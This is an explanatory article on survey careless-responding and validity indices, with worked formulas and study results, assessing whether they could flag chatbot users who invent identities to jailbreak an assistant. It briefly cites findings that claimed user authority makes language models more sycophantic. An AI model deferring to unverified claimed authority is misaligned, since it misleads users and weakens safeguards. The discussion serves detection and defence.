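# Using survey consistency checks to detect incoherent or adversarial chatbot users

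## What survey checks were built to catch, and what a chatbot would need to catch

Careless responding, which psychologists also call insufficient effort responding, means answering questionnaire items without attending to their content. It is common, and *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* (Curran, 2016) gives around 10% of respondents as the best guess for an average study. Careless answers look like everyone else's in the data file, so survey researchers have developed checks to find them. In clinical assessments, patients may exaggerate symptoms to win a disability claim or hide them to get a job. Clinical inventories therefore contain validity scales, sets of items that indicate whether a clinician can interpret the other answers. Many checks of both sorts use a consistency index, which measures how well a person's answers agree with each other,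 with other people's answers or with a statistical model.

Companies that run AI assistants also need to find adversarial users, who try to get an AI system to do what its rules forbid. An input or conversation that gets a model to break its safety rules is called a jailbreak. Some adversarial users lie about who they are. A contradictory questionnaire often comes from someone who was not reading it, and a contradictory conversation may similarly come from someone who is making things up. There is a great deal of evidence about questionnaires, a fair amount about liars in laboratory interviews, and very little about people talking to chatbots.

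### One conversation, two readings

In an invented case, a user tells an assistant that she has been a nurse for eleven years and asks how two sedatives interact. The assistant answers as it would to a clinician. Twenty minutes later she asks what combined dose would stop a patient's breathing, and adds that the topic always comes up in the June exam, the last one "before I finally qualify".

A user who says she has been a nurse for eleven years, but also that she is still in training, seems to contradict herself. She may have invented the nurse to get franker answers and then lost track of the story. But she could also be a nursing assistant who calls herself a nurse because her patients do, and who is now taking the degree. She could be a qualified nurse training for a second qualification, or two flatmates could be sharing an account. The contradiction is equally large in each case, and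 the transcript doesn't show which explanation is true.

The operator has reason to care because what users say about themselves can change what a model produces. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which authority suggested by a user's role made language models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to go along with the user. Models may not accept bolder claims. In the experiments of *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral all told a user who claimed to be their developer that they could not verify this from the conversation alone. They had no employee records, credentials or identity service to consult. The paper codes separately whether a model sets an identity test, whether it accepts the identity, and whether that acceptance changes what the user may do. The nurse asks for no special access, and her job only adds context for the assistant's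 answers, so we can infer little from the developer experiments about how models would treat her claim.

### The user's identity and the model's character

The nurse has given a claimed identity, which is what a user says about who they are, such as their profession, age or authorisation. A role-play persona is a character that the user asks the model to adopt. Suppose she now asks the assistant to play Marta, a gruff ward sister of sixty who hates euphemisms. Marta differs from the nurse in age and temper, but this doesn't contradict anything the nurse has said about herself, because a request to play a character is not a claim about the person making it.

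A crude detector that collects every statement about jobs and ages in the transcript and counts the clashes could easily get this wrong. Users also play characters themselves, and it will sometimes be hard to tell whether a statement is part of the story. "I'm the new doctor on your ward" is dialogue if it comes inside the story, but it is a claimed identity if the user steps outside the story and expects an answer meant for a doctor.

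A user can still use a persona to attempt a jailbreak, by inventing a character who says whatever the assistant may not. The warning sign is then what the user wants the character to say, and the user's own biography may be consistent throughout.

### What the survey methods measure

Survey checks fall into three groups. The simplest use response time and repetition, because people who are not reading tend to finish too fast or tick the same option all the way down the page. Consistency indices flag answers that do not fit together, such as agreement with two statements of opposite meaning, or that do not fit the pattern of other respondents' answers. Infrequency items, also called bogus items, are questions to which almost every attentive, honest person gives the same answer. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) used the item "I have never used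 a computer" in its experiments.

All of these checks detect odd answers, but they don't identify the cause, which is what a chatbot operator mainly needs to know.

### Four kinds of people

Survey researchers built the checks to catch careless respondents. Ward and Meade (2023), in *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, describe them as respondents who fail to read item content or to give it enough attention. A careless chatbot user might type while barely looking at the screen or paste in the wrong paragraph. Careless people mean no harm, but they can resemble people who do. *False feigners* reports an experiment on a version of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long clinical questionnaire. The researchers took valid answer sheets and replaced a growing share of the answers with random or uniform ones. Five of the seven scales they examined, all meant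 to detect exaggeration or concealment, were susceptible to these replacement answers.

People who pay attention and tell the truth can also change their story, because memory adds some details at the second telling and drops others. In *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, Dianiska and Meissner (2023) sent participants on a scavenger hunt across a university campus. They then interviewed most of them twice, a week apart, about one real visit and one invented one. Participants repeated slightly more details about the real visit (about 20) than about the invented one (about 17). The number of details they left out the second time did not differ between the real and invented visits.

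A third kind of person is deceptive but coherent, and past research suggests that looking for contradictions is a poor way to catch them. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) reports that earlier studies of repeated interviews found liars to be at least as consistent as truth-tellers. The usual explanation is that liars memorise a story and repeat it, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time and make small errors. Similarly, *How to Catch a Falsifier* notes that interviewers who make up interviews tend to produce less varied answers than honest interviewers do.

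The closest survey parallel to the false nurse is the participant who lies to get into a paid online study. In four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2016) found that a substantial number of participants misstated their demographics or possessions in order to qualify. When a study sought a rare population, impostors could make up a large proportion of the responses. These participants need to lie only once to qualify, and their later answers need not contradict that lie. When researchers do catch them, it is often with evidence from outside the answers. *Navigating the challenges of imposter participants in online qualitative research*, which discusses a paediatric health study, describes a mismatch between a participant's stated location and that of their internet address as an important red flag, though the researchers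 suspected that some participants had disguised their addresses too.

Some people do contradict themselves because they are deceptive or incoherent, and a consistency check on a chatbot might catch them. *An Inventory of Problems–29 Study on Random Responding* gives the example of someone feigning depression who agrees both that their problems get worse at bedtime and that waking up is the worst part of the day, because they pick the sicker answer every time. Interviewers can also provoke incoherence. Masip's team had 24 people commit a mock crime and claim an innocent alibi, while 24 others really did the innocent tasks. The interviewers demanded quick replies to very specific questions, then repeated the whole interview a week later without warning. Truth-tellers gave the same answer to 89% of the questions and liars to 71%. Consistency alone classified 69% of the 48 people correctly, compared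 with 50% for guessing, even though the procedure was designed to trip liars up.

### How to say how good a detector is

A flag is the detector's output marking a user or conversation as suspect, before anyone acts on it. In a hypothetical example, a detector flags 28 of 100 users for inconsistency.

| Kind of user | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and consistent | 60 | 6 |
| Careless | 10 | 8 |
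| Honestly inconsistent | 10 | 6 |
| Deceptive but coherent | 10 | 1 |
| Deceptive and incoherent | 10 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 28 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags. Some authors report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Both sensitivity and the false-positive rate depend on what counts as a true case. If the aim is to find incoherent accounts, there are 30 true cases, and the detector flags 21 of them, a sensitivity of 70%. It also flags 7 of the other 70 people, a false-positive rate of 10%. A survey researcher might consider these good results.

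Now suppose the aim is to find deceivers and, for simplicity, that every deceiver here is also an adversarial user. With the same flags as before, the detector catches 8 of the 20 deceivers, so its sensitivity falls to 40%. It also flags 20 of the 80 honest people, so its false-positive rate rises to 25%.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a detector scores a random true case higher than a random innocent one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC uses the scores themselves, so nobody has to choose a threshold first. The detector in the table has only two scores, flagged and unflagged, so many pairs tie. Its AUC is 0.80 for incoherence. For deception, the true case scores higher in 30% of pairs and ties in another 55%, so the AUC is 0.30 + 0.275, or about 0.58.

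In the first experiment by Goldammer and colleagues, the best combination of indices detected 69% of partly careless respondents at a false-positive rate of 5%. The experimenters had asked these respondents to answer the last third of a questionnaire carelessly, so the figure does not measure how well the indices detect liars. The probability that a flagged person is a true case also depends on the base rate, the share of true cases among everyone screened, which is arbitrarily set at one in five in the table.

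### What a transfer to conversations assumes

Survey methods will work on conversations only if users give comparable answers, there is a known norm for judging those answers, and incoherence correlates with hostile intent.

Questionnaires are designed to ask a person about the same topic several times, so the answers can be compared. Goldammer and colleagues recommend having at least three suitable pairs of items or half-scales, and preferably many more, before computing a within-person index. A chatbot user mentions facts when they are relevant, and may mention her job only once. Even interview researchers have to work to get comparable answers. Masip and colleagues asked about details such as the colour of an office door, which kept most answers to a word or two, and then repeated the same questions. Their two coders still disagreed about one time in ten on whether a pair of answers matched.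 Free conversation is unlikely to be easier to code, since "nurse" may mean three different jobs.

Indices that compare one person with the rest assume that careful respondents set the norm. Goldammer and colleagues warn that if they don't, an index may flag the careful people instead. A normal conversation with an AI assistant is hard to define, because novelists, students and nurses all use the same assistant for different things. A narrower norm, such as how real nurses answer a question about nursing, looks more promising. Survey research offers some support for this. *MTurk character misrepresentation* found that people who had claimed a false identity could give answers that bore little resemblance to those of people who really fitted the description. However, someone would first have to collect the genuine answers.

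Using consistency checks to detect adversarial users depends mostly on how closely incoherence is linked to hostile intent. The checks can flag careless or forgetful users who mean no harm, and they can miss hostile users who prepare their lies well or say nothing about themselves. Even a detected lie may not be adversarial, since people also give a false age or name to protect their privacy.

Clinical practice has long distinguished random responding from over-reporting. The training slides in University of Minnesota Press' *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015) treat them as different threats with different scales, and list reading difficulties, poor comprehension and confusion among the causes of random answers. Pearson, which sells the MMPI's third edition, still groups inconsistent answering separately from over- and under-reporting. But *An Inventory of Problems–29 Study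 on Random Responding* points out that an uncooperative patient may do both, exaggerating on the items they read and skimming the rest.

The slides also give a rule for calling exaggeration deliberate. The patient must score above 100 on a scale of symptoms that even psychiatric inpatients rarely report, where the average person scores 50, and below 70 on both measures of inconsistency. The clinician therefore needs coherent answers before concluding that someone is faking. Under the same rule, the nurse's slip about the exam would be a reason not to call her a liar until someone had ruled out a misunderstanding.

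## Scoring consistency in questionnaire answers

Most consistency indices are based on the assumption that people who read the questions will vary their answers somewhat, answer consistently when a topic comes up twice, and answer roughly as other people with similar traits do. In the examples below, people rate statements about themselves from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

### Runs and spread

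The length of the longest run of identical answers, often called longstring, is the easiest index to compute. For the answers 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, it is 4 because the same answer appears four times in a row. Computing it requires only the answers and the order in which the person saw the items.

Within-person variability is the standard deviation of one person's answers:

s = √[ Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

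Here xⱼ is the answer to item j, x̄ is the person's average and n is the number of items. Someone who answers 4, 5, 4, 4, 5, 4 gets 0.5, and someone who answers 1, 6, 2, 5, 1, 6 gets 2.4. It isn't obvious which score is more suspicious. *Procedures for Computing Indices of Careless Responding* (Yentes and Wilhelm, 2023), the manual for a free software package, cites one group of researchers who flag low values as a sign of ticking a single column and another who flag high values as a sign of random answers. The package can also compute the index separately for each part of a questionnaire, which helps to find people who gave up near the end.

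Both indices depend on how the items are worded. If a scale contains "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", a person who answers 5 to both has contradicted themselves. But a row of fives may be sincere if every statement on the scale points towards talkativeness. *More than just noise* (2026) notes that reversed items help researchers tell honest runs of identical answers from careless ones, but that these items are harder to read and therefore especially sensitive to carelessness.

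### Agreement with oneself

Psychometric synonyms are pairs of items that people in general answer alike. The researcher searches the whole sample for pairs that correlate strongly, usually above 0.60, and so lets the data choose the pairs. For each person, the first members of the pairs then form one list of answers (a) and the second members another (b), and the index is the correlation between the two lists:

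r = Σ(aⱼ − ā)(bⱼ − b̄) / √[ Σ(aⱼ − ā)² × Σ(bⱼ − b̄)² ]

A careful person should score well above zero. Psychometric antonyms work the same way but use pairs that correlate below −0.60, so a careful person's score should be clearly negative.

Even-odd consistency, also called personal reliability, uses whole scales instead of single pairs of items. The researcher splits each scale into its even-numbered and odd-numbered items, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across scales for each person. This requires at least three scales.

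Suppose a questionnaire has five scales, and one respondent's half-scores are (4, 2, 5, 3, 1) on the odd items and (4, 3, 5, 2, 1) on the even ones. Both sets average 3. The deviations from that average are 1, −1, 2, 0, −2 in the first set and 1, 0, 2, −1, −2 in the second. The products of the paired deviations add up to 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 4 = 9. The squared deviations add up to 10 in each set, so the correlation between the two sets is r = 9 / √(10 × 10) = 0.9.

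Each half-score uses only half of the items, so this correlation understates how consistent the full scales are. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

corrected r = 2r / (1 + r)

The corrected value for this respondent is 1.8 / 1.9, or about 0.95. If the second set were (2, 4, 3, 5, 1) instead, the products would be −1, −1, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 2, so r would be 0.2 and the corrected value would be 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33. The new set contains the same five numbers in a different order, so a measure of spread would be the same for both sets. A common rule of thumb is to flag values below 0.3, so this respondent would narrowly avoid being flagged.

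When r is negative, the correction can give impossible values. An r of −0.5 becomes −2, which is outside the range of a correlation, so whoever programs the index has to set a minimum. The even-odd split is also arbitrary, and other splits can give very different scores. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of conventional and resampled personal reliability in detecting careless responding*, simulated a careful and a careless person answering five four-item scales. The careless person scored 0.26 on one random split and −0.47 on another. The careful person's half-scores all lay between 2.5 and 4, which left little variation for a correlation to detect, and they scored only 0.53 on the even-odd split. Averaged over three random splits, the careful person scored 0.83 and the careless person −0.06. Resampled personal reliability takes such an average over many splits, and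 in these simulations 25 splits worked as well as 100.

The number of scales matters more than the number of splits, because the scales are the data points in the correlation. For detecting people who answered entirely at random, Goldammer and colleagues found an AUC of 0.91 with five scales and 0.99 with fifteen when the items were precise, but only 0.65 and 0.76 when the items were very noisy. Noise also changed the right threshold. To hold the false-positive rate at 5% with fifteen scales, the cutoff had to be about 0.56 for precise items but about −0.09 when half of each scale's items were noisy. With those noisier scales, the usual cutoff of 0.3 would flag far more than 5% of careful respondents.

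All these correlations can be undefined when somebody gives the same answer throughout. A list of answers may then have no variation, which makes the denominator zero. A detector that treats missing scores as harmless would pass some of the most blatant cases.

### Agreement with everyone else

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a person's whole set of answers lies from the sample average, taking into account which answers usually go together:

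D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of the person's answers, m is the list of average answers, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each item varies and how each pair varies together. Take two items that correlate at 0.8 in the sample. Someone who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both gets D² = 2.5. Someone who is 1.5 above average on one and 1.5 below on the other gets D² = 22.5. Each answer is equally unusual on its own, but the second combination is much rarer.

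The person-total correlation, a simpler index than the Mahalanobis distance, correlates one person's answers with the average answer to each item. Both indices require a norm sample in which careful respondents determine the typical pattern of answers. The Mahalanobis distance also requires more people than items, because otherwise the covariance matrix S has no inverse.

### Agreement with a model

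Some patterns are odd even if no two answers contradict each other. Imagine five yes-or-no questions about symptoms, ordered from the most to the least common. Most people with a few symptoms report the common ones. A Guttman error is a pair of questions where the person says no to the more common symptom and yes to the rarer one. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, and g standing before h in the order, the count is:

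G = Σ (1 − x_g) x_h, over all pairs g < h

The pattern 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 has no errors. The pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 has five, since three yeses follow the first no and two follow the second. The largest possible count is the number of yeses times the number of noes, here 3 × 2 = 6, so the normed index is 5/6, or 0.83. For answers on a six-point scale, researchers treat each rating as a series of steps (at least 2, at least 3 and so on) and count the popular steps that a person skipped while taking less popular ones.

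The lz statistic uses probabilities in place of a ranking. It requires an item response model, which estimates how likely a person with a given level of a trait is to give each answer. In the yes-or-no version, with pⱼ as the model's probability of a yes to item j, the calculation is:

L = Σ [ xⱼ ln pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ) ]

E = Σ [ pⱼ ln pⱼ + (1 − pⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ) ]

V = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) [ ln( pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) ) ]²

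lz = (L − E) / √V

The statistic lz equals (L − E)/√V, where L is the log-likelihood of a person's answers, E is its expected value and V is its variance. A large negative lz means that the answers are improbable for a person at that level of the trait. Suppose the model gives someone probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 of reporting each of five symptoms. If the person reports only the three most probable symptoms (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), lz is 1.1. If they report the second, fourth and fifth instead (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), lz is −2.8.

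| Index | What it needs | Suspicious value |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run | Answers in the order shown | High |
| Within-person variability | Several answers on one rating scale | Low for repetition, high for randomness |
| Psychometric synonyms | Three or more strongly correlated pairs, and a sample to find them in | Low |
| Psychometric antonyms | The same, with strongly negative correlations | Near zero or positive |
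| Even-odd or resampled consistency | Three or more scales, preferably fifteen | Low |
| Mahalanobis distance | A norm sample of mostly careful people | High |
| Guttman errors | The popularity of each answer in a sample | High |
| lz | A fitted item response model | Strongly negative |

### The inconsistency scales of the MMPI

The MMPI asks true-or-false questions, and its inconsistency scales count pairs of answers that don't fit together. *Psychometric Functioning of The MMPI-A Restructured Form* (Pitta, 2016) describes these scales in the versions for adolescents. One of them, Variable Response Inconsistency (VRIN), is meant to detect random answering. In the older adolescent version, it has 50 pairs of items with similar or opposite content, and each pair answered inconsistently adds a point. In an invented example, answering true to both "I sleep soundly" and "I lie awake most nights"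 would add one point.

True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) is meant to detect fixed answering, where somebody answers true or false regardless of the question. It uses 24 pairs of items with opposite meanings. Answering true to both items in a pair adds a point and answering false to both subtracts one, so a high total indicates a habit of answering true and a low total a habit of answering false. Random answers produce both kinds of pair, which tend to cancel out, so TRIN can miss them. Pitta cites work by Auke Tellegen on forerunners of the scales in another questionnaire, where TRIN identified 97 to 99% of fixed responders but did not detect inconsistency. VRIN detected inconsistent responders but not fixed ones, and at a strict cutoff it found only about half of the inconsistent cases.

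Some people answer partly at random and partly by favoring "true" or "false" regardless of content. The Combined Response Inconsistency (CRIN) scale covers this mix by counting all the inconsistent pairs, without letting true pairs and false pairs cancel out. In the restructured adolescent version of the MMPI, it has 40 pairs, 27 from the Variable Response Inconsistency (VRIN) scale and 13 from the True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) scale. Pearson lists all three scales in the current MMPI-3.

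Clinicians convert the raw counts to T-scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. They usually treat a score of 80 or more as invalid and interpret scores from 70 to 79 with caution.

There is good evidence that VRIN detects random answering when all the answers are random. In *Detection of Random Responding on the MMPI-2*, Berry, Wetter and colleagues (1991) tested 180 students. Five groups answered the first 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 questions properly, then filled in the rest of the answer sheet without the question booklet. Another group answered every question properly, and another never saw the questions. VRIN and two scales of rarely endorsed symptoms were sensitive to the random answers. In a 1992 study by Paolo and Ryan that Pitta reviews, a VRIN cutoff of 80 correctly classified 87% of random answer sheets and 97% of those from real patients.

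Answer sheets that are only partly random are harder to detect. According to the same review, Clark and Gironda found that VRIN reached 80% sensitivity for people who began answering randomly partway through only when more than 400 items were involved. Detection also depends heavily on the cutoff. In a 1999 study of adolescents by Baer and colleagues, lowering the cutoff from 70 to 61 raised the share of random responders caught from 55% to 95%.

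The scales also flag very different shares of different populations. Whitney, Chille and colleagues (2018), in *Examination of a Combined Response Inconsistency (CRIN) Scale for the MMPI-2-RF*, applied the CRIN cutoff of 80 to 2,273 people from the general population and 1,081 patients in a maximum-security psychiatric hospital. It flagged 0.8% of the first group and 14% of the second. VRIN or TRIN had already flagged 17% of the patients, and CRIN added another 3%. Nobody knew which patients had answered without regard to content, so these figures don't measure how often the flags were correct. Gu, Reddy and colleagues (2017), in *Inconsistent Responding in a Criminal Forensic Setting*, found that 31% of profiles were invalid because of random or fixed responding. They list severe mental illness, low cognitive ability and a lack of interest in the evaluation among the possible causes.

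### Five experiments on careless answering

Goldammer and colleagues ran the broadest test of the survey indices, comparing 14 of them across five experiments. In Study 1, 357 young conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor playing a candidate for non-commissioned officer, then rated the candidate's personality on 60 items. The researchers randomly assigned a third of them to answer carefully, a third to be careless on the last 20 items, and a third to be careless throughout. The careless groups were told to finish the survey as quickly as possible without being caught. The researchers scattered three bogus items among the rest.

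Study 2 repeated this with 341 other conscripts and differently worded items. The instructions in Study 3 did not work as intended, so the researchers did not analyse its accuracy. Studies 4 and 5 each recruited 481 workers from Prolific, a site for paid online studies, who described their own personalities twice. Everyone was careful the first time, and the researchers told about half to answer some or all of the second questionnaire carelessly. The researchers assured this group that there would be no penalty and did not tell them to avoid detection. The direct checks were eight bogus items in Study 4 and eight instructed items, such as "select disagree here", in Study 5.

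The table gives results for people who were careless on a third of the items. The upper rows are AUCs, and "chance" means the index did no better than guessing.

| Measure | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 4 | Study 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check items | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Resampled even-odd consistency | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Psychometric synonyms | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
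| Psychometric antonyms | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Normed Guttman errors | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| lz | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 | chance |
| Response time | 0.68 | chance | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Longest run | chance | chance | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Within-person variability | chance | wrong direction | chance | chance |
| All effective indices: caught at 5% false positives | 69% | 51% | 100% | 61% |
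| All effective indices: caught at 1% false positives | 46% | 25% | 100% | 38% |

Resampled consistency, synonyms and the Mahalanobis distance did well every time. Eight bogus items did much better than three, which did poorly. The longest run and within-person variability were nearly useless for detecting partial carelessness, and their AUCs never exceeded 0.70 even for people who were careless throughout. Response time identified those people much better, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.92.

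Combining indices helps most when the false-positive rate must be low. In Study 1, resampled consistency alone caught 53% of partly careless respondents at a 5% false-positive rate. At a 1% rate it caught only 14%, while the combined set caught 46%. Goldammer and colleagues recommend using several indices that work on different principles, and suggest resampled consistency, Mahalanobis distance and Guttman errors for anyone who wants only three.

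The perfect score in Study 4 is harder to believe. The researchers fitted a model that combined twelve indices to 236 questionnaires from 118 people, then tested it on the same questionnaires. A flexible model tested this way can score well by fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Study 5 used the same questionnaire, instructions and kind of participants, and its combined set caught 61%. That is probably closer to what a new sample would show, although it too comes from a model tested on its own data. In both studies, people always gave the careless answers on a second attempt, just after completing the same questionnaire, and the repetition alone could have made them faster. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of comparison may have affected several indices, including response time and lz.

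The evidence that item wording affects detection comes from comparing the first two studies. Half of the items were reversed in Study 1, while all items on a scale pointed the same way in Study 2. In Study 2, response time no longer detected partial carelessness better than chance, and the longest run and within-person variability no longer did so for full carelessness. The combined set of indices also caught fewer people. However, no single index differed significantly between the two studies after correction for the number of comparisons. That some indices beat chance in only one study is weaker evidence that wording matters than a direct difference would be. The two questionnaires also had different items, so something other than the direction of the wording could explain the results.

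### Whether instructed carelessness resembles the real kind

All of these accuracy figures depend on knowing who was careless, and the experimenters knew because they had asked participants to answer carelessly. *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous* (Denison and Wiernik, 2022) criticizes an experiment that Goldammer's team published in 2020. Participants in that experiment alternated between answering a page carefully and answering a page as instructed. On the instructed pages, one group chose any option they liked and another chose the opposite of their true answer.

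The critics point out that giving the opposite answer requires reading the question, which careless people by definition don't do. They also doubt that anyone's attention switches on and off page by page. They object mainly that both instructions scatter a person's answers, so the experiment was bound to make inconsistency indices look good and the longest run of identical answers look worthless. Some real respondents do tick one column, and Denison and Wiernik cite a dataset in which 3.5% of participants chose the same option repeatedly throughout the survey.

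They suggest giving people a realistic goal, such as finishing as quickly as possible while still appearing careful, and letting them choose how to reach it. The 2024 experiments come close to this, and the longest run still did badly, which answers part of the objection. But participants in the first two studies were trying not to be caught, and ticking one column is the most obvious way to get caught. The later two studies removed that pressure, and the longest run reached AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 for people who were careless throughout. Denison and Wiernik's advice to compute it anyway seems sensible, since it takes almost no effort and catches a type of respondent that the other indices can miss or fail to score.

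Telling people to answer carelessly only imperfectly reproduces natural carelessness, because following the instruction takes effort and natural carelessness comes from a lack of it. Goldammer and colleagues concede that their scenario was hypothetical and may only partly reflect what careless people do. Researchers can instead ask people afterwards whether they paid attention, but the least attentive may answer that question at random too. They can also warn one group that careless people will not be paid and see whether fewer people are flagged, but they still won't know how many people in either group were careless. Experiments that instruct people to be careless are therefore better at ranking the indices than at predicting how many careless people an index will catch in an ordinary survey.

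The critics' distinction between people who ignore the questions and people who read them and answer falsely matters even more for anyone who wants to catch liars, because an index's record with one group evidently doesn't carry over to the other. One of the 14 indices measures how much each person worsens the fit of a statistical model of the whole questionnaire. Goldammer and colleagues included it because it had detected people who were told to make themselves look bad well in an earlier study. It was among the weakest at detecting carelessness, and they advise against using it.

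### Whether screening improves the data

Even an index that detects what it should may not be worth using. In *On the Invalidity of Validity Scales*, Piedmont, McCrae and colleagues (2000) compared volunteers' self-descriptions with ratings by people who knew them. If validity scales identify inaccurate self-descriptions, the two accounts should agree more closely for volunteers who pass them. The researchers found little sign of this and doubted that the scales improve validity.

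One reply is that volunteers have little reason to answer badly. If around 1% of them give invalid answers, as MMPI figures for the general population suggest, then removing those few can hardly change a correlation. Invalid answers may be more common in a secure hospital or a paid online study. Pitta took adolescents' real MMPI answers and replaced growing shares of them with random, all-true or all-false ones. The clinical scales' correlations with outside measures of the adolescents' behaviour and symptoms weakened, and the strength of the correlations depended on the VRIN and TRIN scores. Piedmont and colleagues had looked for this kind of relationship without success. But Pitta inserted the invalid answers herself, so her simulation doesn't show whether ordinary samples contain enough of them for screening to matter.

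## Questions that attentive people nearly always answer the same way

Consistency indices need several comparable answers from each person, but a single answer to an infrequency item can raise suspicion, because the researcher knows in advance how nearly everyone who reads the item will respond.

Some infrequency items are absurd ("All my friends are aliens") and others are very unlikely to be true ("I sleep less than one hour per night"). The Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders* describes two scales by the researcher Cameron Kay that also include frequency items, which nearly everyone agrees with. More than 90% of people agree that they are younger than their parents, for example, while fewer than 10% agree that they can run two miles in two minutes. On Kay's shorter scale, people rate adjectives such as "triangular" and "mortal".

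Instructed-response items state which answer to select. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, give the example "please select four for this item". They also describe a harder version, the instructional manipulation check, which hides the instruction in a long paragraph. Their example seems to lead up to a question about workplace facilities, but ends with an instruction to type "I read the instructions" instead.

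The MMPI has used the same idea for decades. The F scale in its second edition has 60 true-or-false items, all among the first 370 in the booklet, to which people rarely give the scored answer. Someone who answers at random will give the rare answer to about 30 of them, far more than most people do. A second scale, FB, has 40 such items later in the booklet. If a person's T-score on FB is more than 20 points higher than on F, their way of answering probably changed partway through.

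### What a wrong answer can mean

The University of Minnesota Press slides list five possible reasons for a high F score: random answering, fixed answering, deliberate exaggeration, unintentional exaggeration, and severe illness or distress. If VRIN and TRIN both look normal, random and fixed answering are unlikely, and the clinician checks Fp, a 27-item scale of symptoms that even psychiatric inpatients rarely report. A high F score with an Fp score below 70 suggests that the person is very ill, very distressed or exaggerating unintentionally. The F scale is therefore useful mainly because other MMPI scales help to explain a high score, and a survey with two or three bogus items has no such scales.

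A wrong answer to a bogus item is often a sign of inattention, and most researchers who use these items treat it as one. But inattentive people don't necessarily answer at random. In *More than just noise*, 126 of 1,112 participants failed an item that told them to choose "neutral", and 122 of them chose "agree" or "strongly agree". They had probably got into the habit of agreeing. Someone with this habit will fail the "triangular" item and pass the "mortal" one, so it is a good idea to include both kinds.

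People can also read a question but misunderstand what the researcher wants. The polling company Morning Consult tested a check that first told people to select one item from a list, then told them to ignore that and select two particular items. More than half failed, but many of them selected one of the two, so they had evidently read some of the instructions.

Curran and Hauser (2019) had people in two samples speak aloud while answering such questions. People occasionally gave valid reasons for answers that researchers would have counted as wrong. This happened much more often with some items than others, and items written for the purpose tended to work better than those researchers had borrowed or improvised. The best-known example is "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Some careful people chose the neutral option or agreed slightly because they were paid every two weeks. Another item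 asked whether people enjoyed "parabanjology", a made-up word. Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss report in *Examples of Good (and Bad) Attention Check Questions in Surveys* that some participants said they didn't know what it was, but it sounded interesting and they didn't want to rule it out.

Response counts from a larger sample also suggest that items differ widely. Kim, McCabe and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting random responders with infrequency scales using an error-balancing threshold*, gave nine bogus items to 403 students and accepted only the two options at the correct end of a seven-point scale. Their counts give these failure rates:

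| Item | Failed |
|---|---|
| All my friends say I would make a great poodle | 52% |
| I am using a computer currently | 15% |
| I have been to every country in the world | 14% |
| All my friends are aliens | 12% |
| I am paid biweekly by leprechauns | 11% |
| I am enrolled in a Psychology course currently | 9% |
| I sleep less than one hour per night | 9% |
| I have never brushed my teeth | 5% |
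| I do not understand a word of English | 5% |

These figures include careless students, so they overstate how often careful ones failed. But the same students answered all nine items in the same survey, and it is unlikely that half of them stopped paying attention only for the poodle item. Of the 207 who failed that item, 159 chose "neither agree nor disagree", a defensible answer for someone whose friends have never discussed it. In a second sample the item had four options and no midpoint, and only 14% agreed. The computer item may have had a different problem. In this online survey, 33 students strongly disagreed that they were using a computer, and some of them may have been on their phones.

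Some unusual answers are true. Kim and colleagues give the example "I drink more than ten glasses of milk a day", which a few people could honestly endorse. They also point out that attentive people may give silly answers to silly items because they find it funny.

An ordinary bogus item is not designed to detect lying. *Detecting Insufficient Effort Responding with an Infrequency Scale* (Huang, Bowling and colleagues, 2014) reports a pilot with 59 working students, in which scores on eight infrequency items had no significant correlation with a measure of how much people try to make a good impression (r = −0.20). The sample was small, but the result makes sense because a liar who reads an item about being paid by leprechauns has no reason to agree with it.

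### How many misses to allow

Many researchers exclude anyone who misses a single item. This seems reasonable if careful people almost never miss one, but small error rates add up over several items. If a person misses each item with probability p, and the misses are independent, then the probability of missing exactly k out of n items is given by the binomial formula:

P(X = k) = [ n! / (k! (n − k)!) ] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

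Suppose there are ten items and careful people miss each one 5% of the time. About 60% of careful people would miss none (0.95¹⁰), so excluding everyone with a miss would remove the other 40%. About 31.5% would miss exactly one and 7.5% exactly two, which leaves only about 1% who would miss three or more. Someone who picks at random from five options, one of them correct, misses each item 80% of the time and will almost certainly miss at least three.

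| Exclude people who miss at least | Careful people removed, if they miss 5% of items | Careful people removed, if they miss 20% of items | Random responders removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 40% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 2 items | 9% | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 3 items | 1% | 32% | over 99.9% |
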